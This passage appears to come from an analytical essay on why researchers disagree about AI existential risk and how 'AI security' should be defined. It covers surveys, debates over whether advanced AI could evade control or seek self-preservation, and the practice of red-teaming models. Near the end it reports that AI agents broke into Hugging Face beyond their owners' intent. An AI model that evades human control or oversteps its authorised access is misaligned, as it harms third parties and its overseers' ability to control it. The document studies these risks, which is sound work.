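The superforecasters gave a 70% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, while the experts gave 62%. But the superforecasters doubt that such a disaster would lead to a global catastrophe. Some of the panel's forecasters expected earlier, smaller disasters to frighten governments into protecting people before a tenth of humanity could die.

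### How soon

AI Impacts also asked when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. Respondents gave this a 50% chance of happening by 2061 in the 2016 survey, and by 2042 in the latest one. But when AI Impacts asked when machines could take over every occupation, the date was 2098. A machine that can do every task can presumably do every job, so the wording alone seems to have changed the answer by up to 56 years.

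The Forecasting Research Institute's panel defined artificial general intelligence more narrowly, as a commercial system that does almost all desk work better than nine out of ten professionals, at no more than five times the cost of paying them. In the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree such a system existed before 2100 and, if so, an even chance that this would happen by 2050. Someone who held both opinions would give only a $0.8 \times 0.5 = 40\%$ chance of it happening by 2050.

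The panel may be underestimating how fast AI is improving. It predicted that by the end of 2026 the best model would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert about three and a half hours. A model reached three hours and six minutes on 8 May, before the survey had closed.

Christiano's concern is more immediate than the panel's. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, reports that he now sees a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". But the panel's figures suggest that the dispute isn't only about how soon powerful AI will arrive. Its superforecasters expect general intelligence slightly earlier than the experts do, in 2047, yet put the chance of catastrophe at about half the experts' estimate.

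### Tools and agents

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, looked for the beliefs behind experts' risk estimates. He emailed 1,090 people with experience in machine learning, most of them authors from one large conference, and 111 responded. Respondents said how well they knew various technical terms and rated their agreement with nine statements from 1 to 5. Then they read a short passage about AI and rated the statements again.

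Respondents who expected future AIs to be tools without goals of their own also tended to think that talk of catastrophe is overstated and that we can always switch off an AI that misbehaves. This is the view Field calls "AI as controllable tool". Others held the view Field calls "AI as uncontrollable agent". They expected advanced AIs to develop a drive to preserve themselves, and wanted technical researchers to worry about catastrophe. Academics' agreement that we can always switch off a misbehaving AI averaged 2.93 out of 5, compared with 1.29 for safety researchers.

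These beliefs tend to occur together, but the correlations don't show that researchers fall into two distinct groups. Height and weight are also correlated, and most people are near the middle on both. In Field's sample, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% agreed that such risks are overstated, so at least a fifth agreed with both.

Field suggests that much scepticism comes from not knowing the literature. About 63% of his respondents had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name, and those who knew it better were less likely to call the risks overstated. But the correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in that answer ($0.23^2 \approx 0.05$). The causation could also be reversed, since people who are already worried have more reason to read about the subject. Reading the passages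 Field provided also hardly changed people's opinions.

Nearly 980 of the people Field wrote to didn't respond, and another 24 quit before the last third of the survey. He concedes that people interested in AI safety may have been more willing to take part. The sample of safety researchers is especially weak because most came from the fellowship programme that funded the survey, and there were probably only seven of them, since the averages he reports for them are all exact multiples of one-seventh.

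### Where the arguments part

In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) studied arguments about AI risk made in long interviews rather than in survey responses. The interviews came from 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, whose guests include many AI researchers and executives. They used language models to break each argument into premises, which could be facts, forecasts, causal claims, definitions or value judgements. The models then paired optimistic arguments with pessimistic ones and looked for premises that contradicted each other. A contradiction counted as a "root" if it would remain after the others were settled.

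On existential risk, 7,526 pairs of arguments had contradictory conclusions. Claims about cause and effect made up 40% of the roots of these disagreements, forecasts 26%, factual claims 19% and value judgements 11%. Factual claims were a larger share of the premises in those arguments, at 39%. So the guests mostly accept the same account of what AI can do today, agree that extinction would be terrible, and disagree about what will happen next and why.

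Two human reviewers checked 200 of the extracted arguments and had no reservations about 196, so the models seem to have extracted arguments accurately. The sample of guests is a bigger worry because one host chose them, anyone who turned him down is missing, and the thousands of pairs come from just 87 optimistic and 106 pessimistic conclusions. Guests also left more than 40% of their value judgements unstated, so the models had to infer them.

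One of the pairs is LeCun and Yampolskiy. Yampolskiy is a computer scientist who thinks advanced AI can't be controlled. LeCun says that AI will improve gradually and that people have always found countermeasures to new technology. He expects personal AI assistants to block manipulative messages as a spam filter blocks junk mail. The history of spam filtering supports him up to a point, since the spam that got through before each fix did little damage. Yampolskiy answers that people have a chance to recover from a mistake in cybersecurity but not from an existential one. He argues that keeping a superintelligence safe for good would mean writing the most complex software ever and keeping it free of bugs for a century or more.

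So can repeated small repairs keep a system safe when the first failure may be final? Suppose that AI fails seriously $n$ times, that engineers repair it after every failure they survive, and that each failure has a chance $q$ of being the last. The chance of getting through all of them is

$$(1-q)^n$$

If $q$ is zero, as it nearly is with spam, the repairs can go on forever. If $q$ is 10%, humanity has about a 35% chance of surviving ten failures, and the chance keeps shrinking towards zero as the failures continue. That is Yampolskiy's conclusion. But suppose that each repair also halves the danger of the next failure, so that $q$ goes from 10% to 5%, then 2.5%, and so on. The chance of surviving every failure, however many there are, is then

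$$\prod_{k=0}^{\infty}\left(1-\frac{0.1}{2^k}\right) \approx 0.81$$

Repairs can therefore work even when a failure might be final, provided that they reduce the danger fast enough and the early failures are fairly harmless. (More than half of the 19% risk comes from the first failure.) LeCun and Yampolskiy could accept the same arithmetic and still disagree about the risk. LeCun expects gradual progress, which would give engineers fairly harmless early failures to learn from. Yampolskiy expects systems that rewrite themselves and interact with malicious people, so lessons from one failure may not apply to the next.

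People who work on the security of AI systems will find LeCun's picture familiar, since they spend much of their time repairing systems after an attack. People who guard model weights have a problem more like Yampolskiy's, because fixing the flaw that allowed a theft doesn't recover the stolen weights.

### What counts as evidence

Khlaaf, of the AI Now Institute, rejects most of these numbers. She told Scripps News that scientific claims have to be falsifiable, and that this is what separates them from religious ones. According to Mediafax, she objects that people discuss extinction without quantifiable evidence while concrete technical dangers, such as using AI models to run nuclear systems, need rigorous testing. (Some critics go further and say that talk of extinction distracts from present harm.)

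Safety engineers can estimate the odds of accidents that have never happened because they have tested the parts involved. If tests show that each of a reactor's two independent valves fails once in a thousand uses, both will fail together about once in a million. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that p(doom) has no standard method of calculation, and that each figure reflects one person's judgement of factors such as how hard alignment is. Hinton says that nobody knows how to estimate the risk. Yudkowsky is certain enough of the danger to have co-written a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, but he won't give a percentage.

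Larsen's virus shows how hard such claims are to test. Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning who also has a doctorate in microbiology, told Scripps News that making a pathogen is like building a Lego model without instructions, where one misplaced piece ruins it. Xing knows what goes wrong in laboratories today, but Larsen is talking about a system much more intelligent than anyone working in them, and no experiment on present models can settle what such a system could do.

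Khlaaf's standard is also a problem for the optimists, because "we will keep control of superintelligent machines" is no easier to test than "we won't". But both sides can make smaller predictions that are testable within a few years, and the Forecasting Research Institute asked its 22 participants to look for these.

### Who has to prove it

Those participants also disagreed about the burden of proof, according to Vox's *Why can’t anyone agree on how dangerous AI will be?* (2024). People who start from the fact that no technology has yet ended humanity will want very strong evidence that AI could, while people who think it is obviously dangerous to create things smarter than ourselves will want evidence from those who say AI is safe.

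The starting point matters a great deal even if both sides interpret new evidence the same way. Suppose an experiment produces a result that is ten times as likely if AI is going to cause a catastrophe as if it isn't. By Bayes' rule, both sides should multiply their odds by ten. The worried group's 20% is odds of 1 to 4, which become 10 to 4, or about 71%. The sceptics' 0.12% becomes about 1.2%. Both groups have responded correctly, but they are now 70 percentage points apart instead of 20. The result would have to be about 200 times as likely, rather than ten, to bring the sceptics up to the worried group's original 20%.

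While the evidence is still unclear, policy depends on who has the burden of proof. Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the International AI Safety Report, told Canada's House of Commons in March that it is unacceptable to deploy dangerous models that "could evade human control". By that standard, developers have to show they can control a model before releasing it. The journalist Derek Thompson argues that extraordinary measures, such as keeping some products off the market, are justified because AI develops abilities its makers didn't foresee. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, a reply to him, puts the burden on whoever wants such measures. It proposes that governments first do the ordinary work of making society more resilient, and warns that otherwise they may be forced into restrictions that cost more and work less well.

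### A position outside both camps

That reply defends a view first set out in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They compared AI to electricity and the internet, which changed nearly everything but took decades to do so. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan explain why it would be wrong to class Narayanan and Kapoor as sceptics.

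Kapoor and colleagues chart how seriously people take AI's power to transform society against how seriously they take the obstacles between a new ability and its effects. For example, some people believe AI will soon cure nearly all diseases because they expect superintelligence to overcome every obstacle, an expectation shared by some of the industry's fiercest critics. Others reply only that clinical trials take years. Kapoor and colleagues agree, but also ask how to make the trials faster.

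They expect AI to keep improving quickly, and they take seriously the possibility that it will automate AI research. In their tests, expert reviewers rejected the research papers AI agents produced, and they plan to repeat the tests as models improve. They regard alignment as only one of many defences and want resilience to become the central one.

A criminal doesn't have to wait for clinical trials or retrain a workforce, so the obstacles that slow AI's benefits may not slow its misuse. The reply to Thompson concedes this, which is why it relies on resilience. Kapoor himself expects attackers to have a temporary advantage in cybersecurity, according to Mediafax. The claim that resilience would be enough against a takeover depends, like LeCun's argument, on the early failures leaving people time to respond.

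### The same dangers in a different order

People can agree on a full list of dangers and still disagree about which to work on first. Suppose that the hospital tester and the man at the model developer both think AI could take over and kill everyone, and both think it could help someone start a pandemic. They agree on how likely the pandemic is and how many it would kill. But he gives takeover a 10% chance and she gives it 0.1%. With 8.3 billion people alive, and numbers invented for the pandemic, their estimates look like this:

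| Danger | Chance | Deaths if it happens | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover, his estimate | 10% | 8.3 billion | 830 million |
| Takeover, her estimate | 0.1% | 8.3 billion | 8.3 million |
| Pandemic, both estimates | 10% | 200 million | 20 million |

He puts takeover first and she puts the pandemic first. She hasn't dismissed takeover, and 8.3 million expected deaths is still an enormous number.

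They might still spend the money the same way. Suppose a budget could remove either a fifth of the pandemic risk, saving 4 million lives in expectation, or a thousandth of the takeover risk. Spending it on takeover would save 830,000 lives by his estimate and 8,300 by hers, so both should choose the pandemic. He would switch if the same money could remove more than about half a percent of the takeover risk. She would still choose the pandemic even if that work saved only a tenth as many lives, unless the takeover work also became far more effective.

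### People who don't exist yet

The table counts only people alive now. Extinction would also prevent all future births, whereas the population could recover after a pandemic that killed 200 million. If 100 billion people would otherwise be born, and preventing a life is as bad as ending one, the tester's expected loss from takeover rises from 8.3 million lives to about 108 million, well above the expected loss from the pandemic. She would then put takeover first too, though she still gives it a 0.1% chance.

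Ord and Bostrom give future people great weight. Kasirzadeh associates both with longtermism, the view that improving the distant future is among the most important things we can do. By contrast, the philosopher Jan Narveson argued in the 1970s that morality is about making people happy and is indifferent to whether we create more happy people. If he's right, extinction is terrible for those who die, but the absence of later generations adds nothing to the loss. Economists often reach a less extreme position by discounting the future. At 3% a year, a life a century from now counts for about a twentieth of a life today, and one 500 years from now for less than a millionth.

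How much weight people give to future generations probably explains less of the dispute about AI than its prominence in philosophy suggests. Value judgements were a minor source of disagreement among the podcast guests, and someone who accepts Hubinger's 10% can be alarmed without considering anyone born after 2036. The weight given to future generations matters more for someone like the tester, whose estimate is low enough that the order of her list depends on how many people she counts.

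## How researchers are divided into communities

Arguments over extinction and future generations are a popular explanation for why the field can't agree on what "AI security" means. Written out as an argument, the explanation goes like this:

1. Researchers disagree about long-term risk from AI.
2. They choose their problems and their colleagues according to what they believe about it.
3. The groups that form in this way come to use the same words differently.
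4. Therefore the field has no shared definition of AI security.

The first premise, that researchers disagree about the risk of catastrophe, is secure, since their estimates run from about zero to near certainty. The argument depends mostly on the second premise, that this disagreement causes them to form separate communities. For that to be true, people who fear a takeover must work together because they fear it. If everyone in a laboratory is worried about extinction, they may have joined because they were worried, or they may have become worried by working with people who already were.

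### Who writes papers with whom

Roytburg and Miller (2025) provide the best numbers on separate communities in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*. They used co-authorship to study the split between AI safety and AI ethics. Their main measure is homophily, the share of co-authorship links that join two people from the same community.

In a hypothetical field of six researchers, Ana, Ben and Cleo work on safety, and Dov, Ella and Finn work on ethics. Each pair of safety researchers has written a paper together, which makes three links. Ella has written with Dov and with Finn, which makes two more, and Cleo has written with Dov, which makes the sixth. Homophily is the share of links that stay inside a group, here 5/6, or about 83%. The only link between the groups is the one between Cleo and Dov, so the groups would lose contact if either of them retired.

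To divide researchers into communities, Roytburg and Miller collected 102,329 papers published between 2020 and 2025 at twelve machine learning, language processing, ethics and security venues. They kept papers that matched at least one of 114 safety keywords (such as "reward hacking" or "jailbreaking") or 102 ethics keywords (such as "algorithmic bias" or "surveillance technology"), then used a language model to remove irrelevant ones. That left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors.

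Each paper got a score:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{safety keywords matched}}{\text{safety keywords matched} + \text{ethics keywords matched}}$$

A paper with a score of 1 counts as pure safety, a score of 0 as pure ethics, and anything in between as mixed. Of the papers, 44.6% were pure safety, 45.9% pure ethics and 9.5% mixed. Authors got scores from their papers in the same way. Roytburg and Miller's network of authors included only the 4,564 people with at least two papers.

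They found homophily of 83.1%, about the same as in the toy network. If two groups of similar size chose co-authors without regard to the label, only about half of the links would be within a group. According to the abstract, 5% of papers account for more than 85% of the connections between the two fields. In the detailed results, the best-connected 5% of authors are on 88.1% of the shortest routes between safety and ethics.

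The second finding is weaker than it sounds. When Roytburg and Miller kept the network the same but assigned the labels at random, the top 5% of authors were still on 86.4% of the routes. In a network like this one, a few people with very many co-authors will connect almost any two groups, not just safety and ethics.

Distances between authors show a similar pattern. Five or fewer co-authorship links connected 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs, compared with 21.5% when labels were random. But only 15.0% of ethics–ethics pairs were connected this closely. By this measure, ethics researchers are slightly further from one another than from safety researchers, which is unexpected for a supposedly closed community.

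There is also a problem with the 83.1%. Of the authors with two or more papers, 51% were mixed, and it matters a lot how they entered the count. Let $a$ be the number of links between two safety authors, $b$ the number between two ethics authors, and $c$ the number that cross. Roytburg and Miller report that 73.5% of safety authors' links and 68.2% of ethics authors' links stay inside the group. Up to rounding, $a = 100$, $b = 77$ and $c = 36$ fit both figures, and they give

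$$\frac{a+b}{a+b+c} = \frac{177}{213} \approx 83.1\%$$

The published total seems to include only two kinds of author, with no "mixed" category. Yet mixed authors can't have been left out. A pure safety author and a pure ethics author can never share a paper, because the paper's keywords would make at least one of them mixed. Links between the two fields must therefore involve mixed authors, whom Roytburg and Miller must have assigned to one side or the other. When two people who have both written about jailbreaks and racial bias publish together, their link may count as evidence that the fields are separate if both were assigned to the same side.

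The method also produces some of the clustering. Two students who wrote both of their papers together automatically get the same label, because the same papers are used to link them and to label them. Randomly reassigning the labels doesn't correct for this, because it removes the connection between a paper's words and its authors' labels.

The mixed half may be smaller than it looks. When Roytburg and Miller tested their keywords on 225 papers they had sorted by hand, the safety list wrongly flagged 41.3% of the papers it should have ignored, and the ethics list 56%. The language model removed papers that belonged to neither field, but the scores still depend on keywords, so a stray phrase in an abstract can get a specialist classed as "mixed".

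I would still expect a real divide to remain after better labelling.

The 83% figure is well above half, and much of the difference probably reflects who works with whom. But it gives little support to the second premise, because nobody asked the authors what they believed. A researcher who tests chatbots for jailbreaks counts as "safety" even if she doesn't take talk of extinction seriously.

The study also can't distinguish safety research from security research. "Prompt injection" and "red teaming" are on the safety list, so the woman who tests the hospitals' email assistant would count as a safety researcher. The language model was instructed to reject papers on traditional cybersecurity threats, so most work on guarding a developer's files would not appear.

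### Two kinds of red team

A division closer to AI security is among red teamers, who do the same job under the same name. A red team attacks a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses before someone else does. According to CSET's *What Does AI Red-Teaming Actually Mean?* (2023), the term became popular through Cold War military exercises in which red represented the enemy. It later spread from the military to cybersecurity, and from there to AI.

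The meaning of "red-teaming" changed as the term moved into AI. At the hacker conference DEF CON in August 2023, thousands of people signed up to "red-team" eight language models, mostly by typing prompts that might make the models misbehave. CSET pointed out that this narrow use leans towards safety and leaves out much of security, such as model theft. This is decent evidence for the third premise, that separate groups come to use the same words differently.

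*From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) describes how far apart AI red teams and cybersecurity red teams are. It relies on a systematic review from the same year by largely the same people, "What can GenAI red-teaming learn from cyber red-teaming?" The review covered 99 papers on AI red teams and 69 on cybersecurity red teams, and found that the two groups worked mostly independently, with their own researchers, conferences and tools. The teams attacked an AI component in all of the AI papers and in none of the cybersecurity papers.

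The AI papers also had gaps. None reported the preparatory stage, in which a team agrees with the owner on what it may attack, or the stages of scanning the network and looking for weak points in ordinary software.

A real attacker targeting the hospitals would try both breaking into their computer systems and emailing the AI assistant, and would use whichever worked. A cybersecurity team might break in through an outdated server without thinking to email the assistant, while an AI team might send it many emails and miss that the patient records database still has its factory password.

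The separation also affects how teams disclose the flaws they find. Cybersecurity has established procedures for telling everyone affected by a flaw, but AI red teams often don't follow them. Sinha and colleagues give the example of Nasr and colleagues, who found a way to extract training data from language models. OpenAI heard about the weakness and fixed it, but Google later released models with the same weakness.

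Sinha and colleagues describe practical differences between cybersecurity and AI red-teaming. Cybersecurity teams have had decades to build tools and rules, while AI red-teaming is new and much of its software is abandoned research code. Flaws in AI models are also harder to repair than flaws in ordinary software. Views about long-term risk are unlikely to explain the division, since someone who tests passwords and someone who tests prompts can both think that extinction is far-fetched and still never meet.

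People who want to keep AI security separate from cybersecurity argue that AI differs in kind from other software, so it needs its own centres for reporting flaws. They also argue that cybersecurity's habits would impose the wrong structure on a young field. They don't appeal to extinction either. Sinha and colleagues answer that attackers don't care which kind of problem they exploit.

The review has limits too. It counts only published papers, so it probably misses work such as a bank's security team attacking the bank's own chatbot. Its authors also want the two fields to merge, and several work at an institute with a long history in cybersecurity. But *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) likewise finds a "critical disconnect" between established practice in cybersecurity and the way people test AI.

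An employer can close the gap between the safety and security communities if it wants to. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) describes a Microsoft team that has tested more than 100 products for both safety and security. The team uses one scheme for describing threats, and its members didn't first have to agree on how likely AI is to cause human extinction.

### How a community keeps going

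The case that beliefs divide researchers into communities is stronger for people who work on AI safety. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) studies what it calls an epistemic community, a group with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. It traces the community's ideas to longtermism, the study of existential risk, and effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Four activities kept the community going: web forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions.

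They begin with an imaginary computer science student interested in the ethics of her subject. She joins a student group, reads Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, follows the forums, and decides to spend her career on risks from AI. She then takes a job building language models and reads the forums' safety papers in her spare time.

The student's choice of career fits the second premise, because she bases it on her beliefs. But she formed those beliefs after she went looking for like-minded people who cared about ethics and found a group that happened to be reading Bostrom. If she had found a group reading about racial bias in facial recognition, she might have become an AI ethics researcher who was critical of Bostrom. People can get their beliefs from a community as well as choose one that fits beliefs they already have. A study of one community at one time can't show how much each of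 these happens, and Ahmed and colleagues deliberately left parallel communities such as AI ethics for others to examine in depth.

They also describe how the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried put a large amount into these causes in 2022 through the FTX Future Fund, which strengthened many of the community's organisations. The fund dissolved after his company went bankrupt the same year, but the community carried on. It therefore didn't depend on him, though it may well have grown faster because of his money.

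Harriet Farlow, the Australian company founder who complained about the attention to model weights, has spent several years translating between this community and cybersecurity. She says the two often want similar things but describe them differently. Safety researchers talk about alignment and control, while cybersecurity professionals talk about compliance, threat models and risk registers (lists of what could go wrong and who has to deal with it). They also read different websites and go to different conferences. In her experience, cybersecurity professionals don't reject worries about losing control of AI, but they aren't paid to work on them.

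Farlow also reports that people who take her course in AI security tend to leave it alarmed about AI safety. If she is right, their beliefs changed during training. But they return to the same employers, who want their chatbots to pass audits, and many can't find jobs where they could use their skills on the dangers that now worry them. This counts against the second premise, because these people hold the belief but it doesn't determine which problems they work on. However, her students chose the course and may be unusually easy to alarm about AI.

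### Does talk of extinction distract from present harm?

Disagreement about long-term risk could also divide people by making them compete for attention. Many critics say that talk of extinction distracts from the harm AI does now. A researcher who believes this has a reason to avoid people who talk about extinction, even if they would make good colleagues.

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, turned the complaint into an argument with two premises. The first says that talk of existential risk has four effects:

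- it increases hype about AI and investment in it;
- it lets technology executives dominate debates about policy, where they argue for regulating themselves;
- it lets AI companies steer public discussion towards future risks;
- it leads politicians to write laws about future AI.

The second premise is that if talk of existential risk has these effects, it distracts from the harm AI is doing today. The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise.

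Swoboda and colleagues find little support for either. They think ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the fear and the growth in generative AI investment, which rose almost eightfold in a year to $25.2 billion. Executives in other industries are also prominent in policy debates, and those in tobacco and energy gained that prominence by playing risks down. Companies still have to worry about present harm. In February 2024 Google took its image generator offline after it produced biased and historically inaccurate pictures. As for politicians, California's governor signed several bills on problems such as deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risks.

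They dispute the second premise, arguing that attention isn't a fixed quantity and that worry about one danger can spread to others. They admit there may be some trade-offs. For instance, someone concerned with present harm might prioritize cleaning biased material out of training data, while someone concerned with a takeover might consider it a waste of time.

The paper's examples refute the claim that politicians and companies ignore present harm. A careful critic would make the weaker claim that they would do more about it if nobody were talking about extinction. A list of bills can't settle that, because it doesn't show which other bills would have been written. One of the paper's seven authors works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks from AI, but this doesn't affect the logic.

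The critics' wording can also assume what the two sides disagree about. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a 2023 editorial in the journal Nature that called for discussing "actual risks" instead of "fearmongering narratives about existential risks". But people who expect an AI takeover consider it an actual risk.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested part of the argument in three online experiments. They ran these in 2024 with 10,800 people, 1,500 from Britain and the rest from the United States. Participants read five news headlines, with short introductions, about either AI as a threat to humanity, its present harms, or its benefits, except for a control group that read none. Everyone then rated AI's dangers and benefits on whether AI could cause each outcome, how likely the outcome was within ten years, and how much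 it would matter, although only the third study asked about all three.

The headlines about extinction raised people's rating of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and by 0.25 in the third. Concern about present harms didn't consistently fall. People in every group thought AI was more able and more likely to cause present harms than existential ones.

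In the second study, however, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After a correction for the number of tests Hoes and Gilardi ran, this drop just missed the usual standard for significance ($p = 0.051$). It was probably a fluke, because the third study, which was larger, with 4,800 people, found a small difference in the opposite direction that could easily have been due to chance.

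These experiments measured what members of the public think after reading a few headlines. They didn't measure research funding, jobs or parliamentary time, which many of the critics are worried about. A participant can rate both bias and extinction an 8, but a foundation with a million pounds can't spend the full amount on both. Participants also read the headlines for only a few minutes, and a decade of such headlines might have a different effect.

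*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a commentary on the study, nevertheless concludes from it that the distraction claim "simply is not true". That conclusion is right about the public's short-term concern but goes too far about everything else. Testing the claim for funding would require examining how particular funders divided their money before and after they took up existential risk, and comparing them with funders who never did.

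The belief that safety research takes funding from ethics research can keep the two groups apart even if it is false. An ethics researcher who thinks safety researchers are taking her funding may turn down a joint project with them.

### Other causes of the divide

Training and methods can separate researchers who agree about everything else. If two students both put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 5%, but one takes a doctorate in machine learning and the other trains in network security, ten years later they will know different attacks, use different tools, and have few colleagues in common. Differences like these seem to explain most of the division between the red teams. Methods also separate safety researchers, who tend to attack models, from ethics researchers, who tend to audit the models' effects on people.

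Publishing in different places then keeps the groups apart. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes how researchers worried about existential risk built an intellectual world of their own outside the universities. A forum post can reach other safety researchers within a day, but an ethics professor may never see it. Such posts are also missing from the study of co-authors, which covered only conference papers. In the 2026 version of that study, Roytburg and Miller attribute the divide to separate conferences, funding streams and university departments. They didn't measure how much each contributes, so this is only a reasonable guess.

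The influence of funders is harder to separate from that of beliefs. Bankman-Fried's fund supported work on existential risk because he thought it important, but some of the people it paid may just have needed a grant. A few donors' beliefs could therefore shape a field where many people rarely think about extinction. By contrast, there were no grants for AI security when Farlow wanted to work on it, so she started a company and sold training to organisations worried about privacy and regulators.

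Employers may matter most in the parts of AI security that deal with systems already in use. The hospitals pay their tester to stop leaks, and the developer pays its employee to stop spies. Both would still have the same work to do if they swapped opinions about extinction. People with strong views can change jobs, and those who work on containing AI agents have often done so. Beliefs about long-term risk probably explain more about that group, and about the quarrel between safety and ethics, than about the rest of the field.

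The last step of the original argument has a separate weakness, because people who use "AI security" differently don't always belong to camps with different views of the future. HiddenLayer uses the term for AI tools that defend networks, while Lin and colleagues use it for protecting AI systems. Neither definition depends on how likely a catastrophe is. Conversely, someone who fears a takeover and someone who fears only Chinese competition can both use the term to mean guarding model weights, and can work together.

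## Arguments for a narrow and for a broad definition

People who share the same fears about the future can still disagree about how much "AI security" should cover. Some would limit the term to one kind of work, such as protecting AI systems from deliberate attack, while others would include any serious danger from AI. Researchers have debated the scope of "AI safety" far more, so most of the evidence comes from that debate and applies to "AI security" only by analogy. The analogy is imperfect, partly because "AI security" has an established use meaning one country's lead over another, and hardly anyone uses "AI safety" that way.

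### The case for a narrow definition

People who want a narrow definition can argue like this:

1. A term guides people's work only if it leaves something out.
2. Different threats call for different skills.
3. When a term stretches, a weak test can pass for a strong one.

Therefore "AI security" should cover one kind of threat, and other work should have other names.

Baldwin (1997) argues in *The concept of security* that if "national security" covers threats to everything a state values, it means nearly the same as national welfare and no longer helps anyone choose between policies. Fearnley and Habli (2025), in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, describe two critics who had a similar worry about "AI safety". After the 2023 AI Safety Summit, the Oxford philosopher John Tasioulas complained that its declaration had stretched safety to include "pretty much all values under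 the sun". The journalist Reed Albergotti asked readers to imagine that the US workplace safety agency also had to prevent discrimination.

Broad definitions also exclude some work. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) defines AI safety research as any research project that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI. That still excludes work on who may legitimately hold power over AI and on using AI to give citizens new forms of political representation. A definition can therefore be broad and still have the boundary that a useful term needs.

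Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, describes what goes wrong when people borrow a method from another field without knowing its limits. Machine parts fail at random, so engineers can measure how often a valve sticks and estimate how often the machine will break down. Methods that rely on random failure rates won't find the faults in an AI model, because software fails from mistakes in its design, such as two parts of a program changing the same number at once. Khlaaf also thinks threat modelling is the wrong tool for finding harm that a system does to others, because threat modelling is meant to protect the system.

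Different skills are a good reason to have specialists, but not necessarily separate fields. Surgeons and psychiatrists learn very different things, but both practise medicine. A defender of the narrow definition could reply that patients usually know which specialist they need, whereas a hospital group that advertises for an "AI security engineer" may hire someone whose only experience is in protecting model weights.

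The worry about weak tests is more serious, because people rely on the results. Khlaaf's example is "red-teaming", which took on a narrower meaning in AI. A cybersecurity red team's exercise shows whether an organisation can detect an attack and respond. Trying to get harmful output from a model doesn't show this, so Khlaaf would call it stress testing. A manager who hears that someone has "red-teamed" the hospitals' email assistant may wrongly assume that her staff would notice a real attack.

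### Alignment, requirements and safety

Khlaaf makes the same complaint about "safety". In engineering, a requirement is something a system is supposed to do. Safety means that the system doesn't harm people, property or the natural environment, whether it works as intended or fails. Alignment means making a system do what people want, so Khlaaf classes it as a kind of requirement. She objects when AI developers treat it as safety, because a system can do what its makers intended and still hurt someone.

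She gives the example of a self-driving car that has to get into the correct lane before a turn. That is a requirement. A matching safety rule says that the car must not cross into a lane if this would force anyone driving at a legal speed to brake, accelerate or corner at more than 2 metres per second squared. Suppose the car moves over at 15 metres per second, 20 metres ahead of someone doing 25. Ignoring reaction time, the driver behind must brake at

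$$\frac{(25-15)^2}{2 \times 20} = 2.5 \text{ m/s}^2$$

to avoid a collision. The car has got into the correct lane, as its makers wanted, and has broken the safety rule.

In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) apply this criticism to armed forces that adopt general-purpose AI models. They accuse AI companies and AI safety organisations of "safety revisionism", which means taking over the vocabulary of safety engineering without its standards.

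Their main example is the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular setting. Traditionally, society first decides how much risk it will tolerate, and the safety case must then show that the system stays within that limit. Engineers often express the limit as a number. At the lowest of four standard levels, a safety device may fail up to 10% of the times it is needed, and at the highest level no more than 0.01%. If a plant needs its emergency cut-off five times a year, the worst permitted device would fail about once every two years at the lowest level and about once every 2,000 years at the highest.

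Khlaaf and Myers West find no such numbers in AI developers' claims that a model won't cause a "large-scale catastrophe". They also criticise Google DeepMind for describing a target that it bases on a safety case, when the target usually comes first. A developer that sets its own target can choose one it expects to meet. They fear that officials will see familiar words and approve systems with only "a veneer of safety".

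This is the best evidence for the narrow side, though it has weaknesses. Khlaaf concedes in her 2023 report that nobody can yet calculate failure rates for AI models as engineers do for control equipment, and that many of the usual ways of checking software don't work on them. Developers therefore can't just go back to the older tests. She proposes that they at least state the conditions in which a system is supposed to work. A car that is safe on a motorway in clear weather may not be safe in a city, and an assistant that is safe for booking appointments may not be for answering questions about medicines.

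Khlaaf and Myers West also treat the idea that AI systems might act on their own as speculative. That view was easier to defend in April 2025 than after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Those agents went beyond what their owners intended and harmed someone else, so evidence about alignment belongs in a safety assessment even by the engineers' definition, though it can't be the whole assessment.

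Narrow definitions can mislead people too. If "AI security" meant only resistance to hostile inputs, a developer could pass every test and still leave its model weights unprotected from theft. Harding and Kirk-Giannini worry that if "AI safety" covers only catastrophes from future systems, companies can talk about safety while resisting rules for the systems they already sell. Whether a definition is narrow or broad, readers may assume a tester checked more than she did.

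### How a word widens

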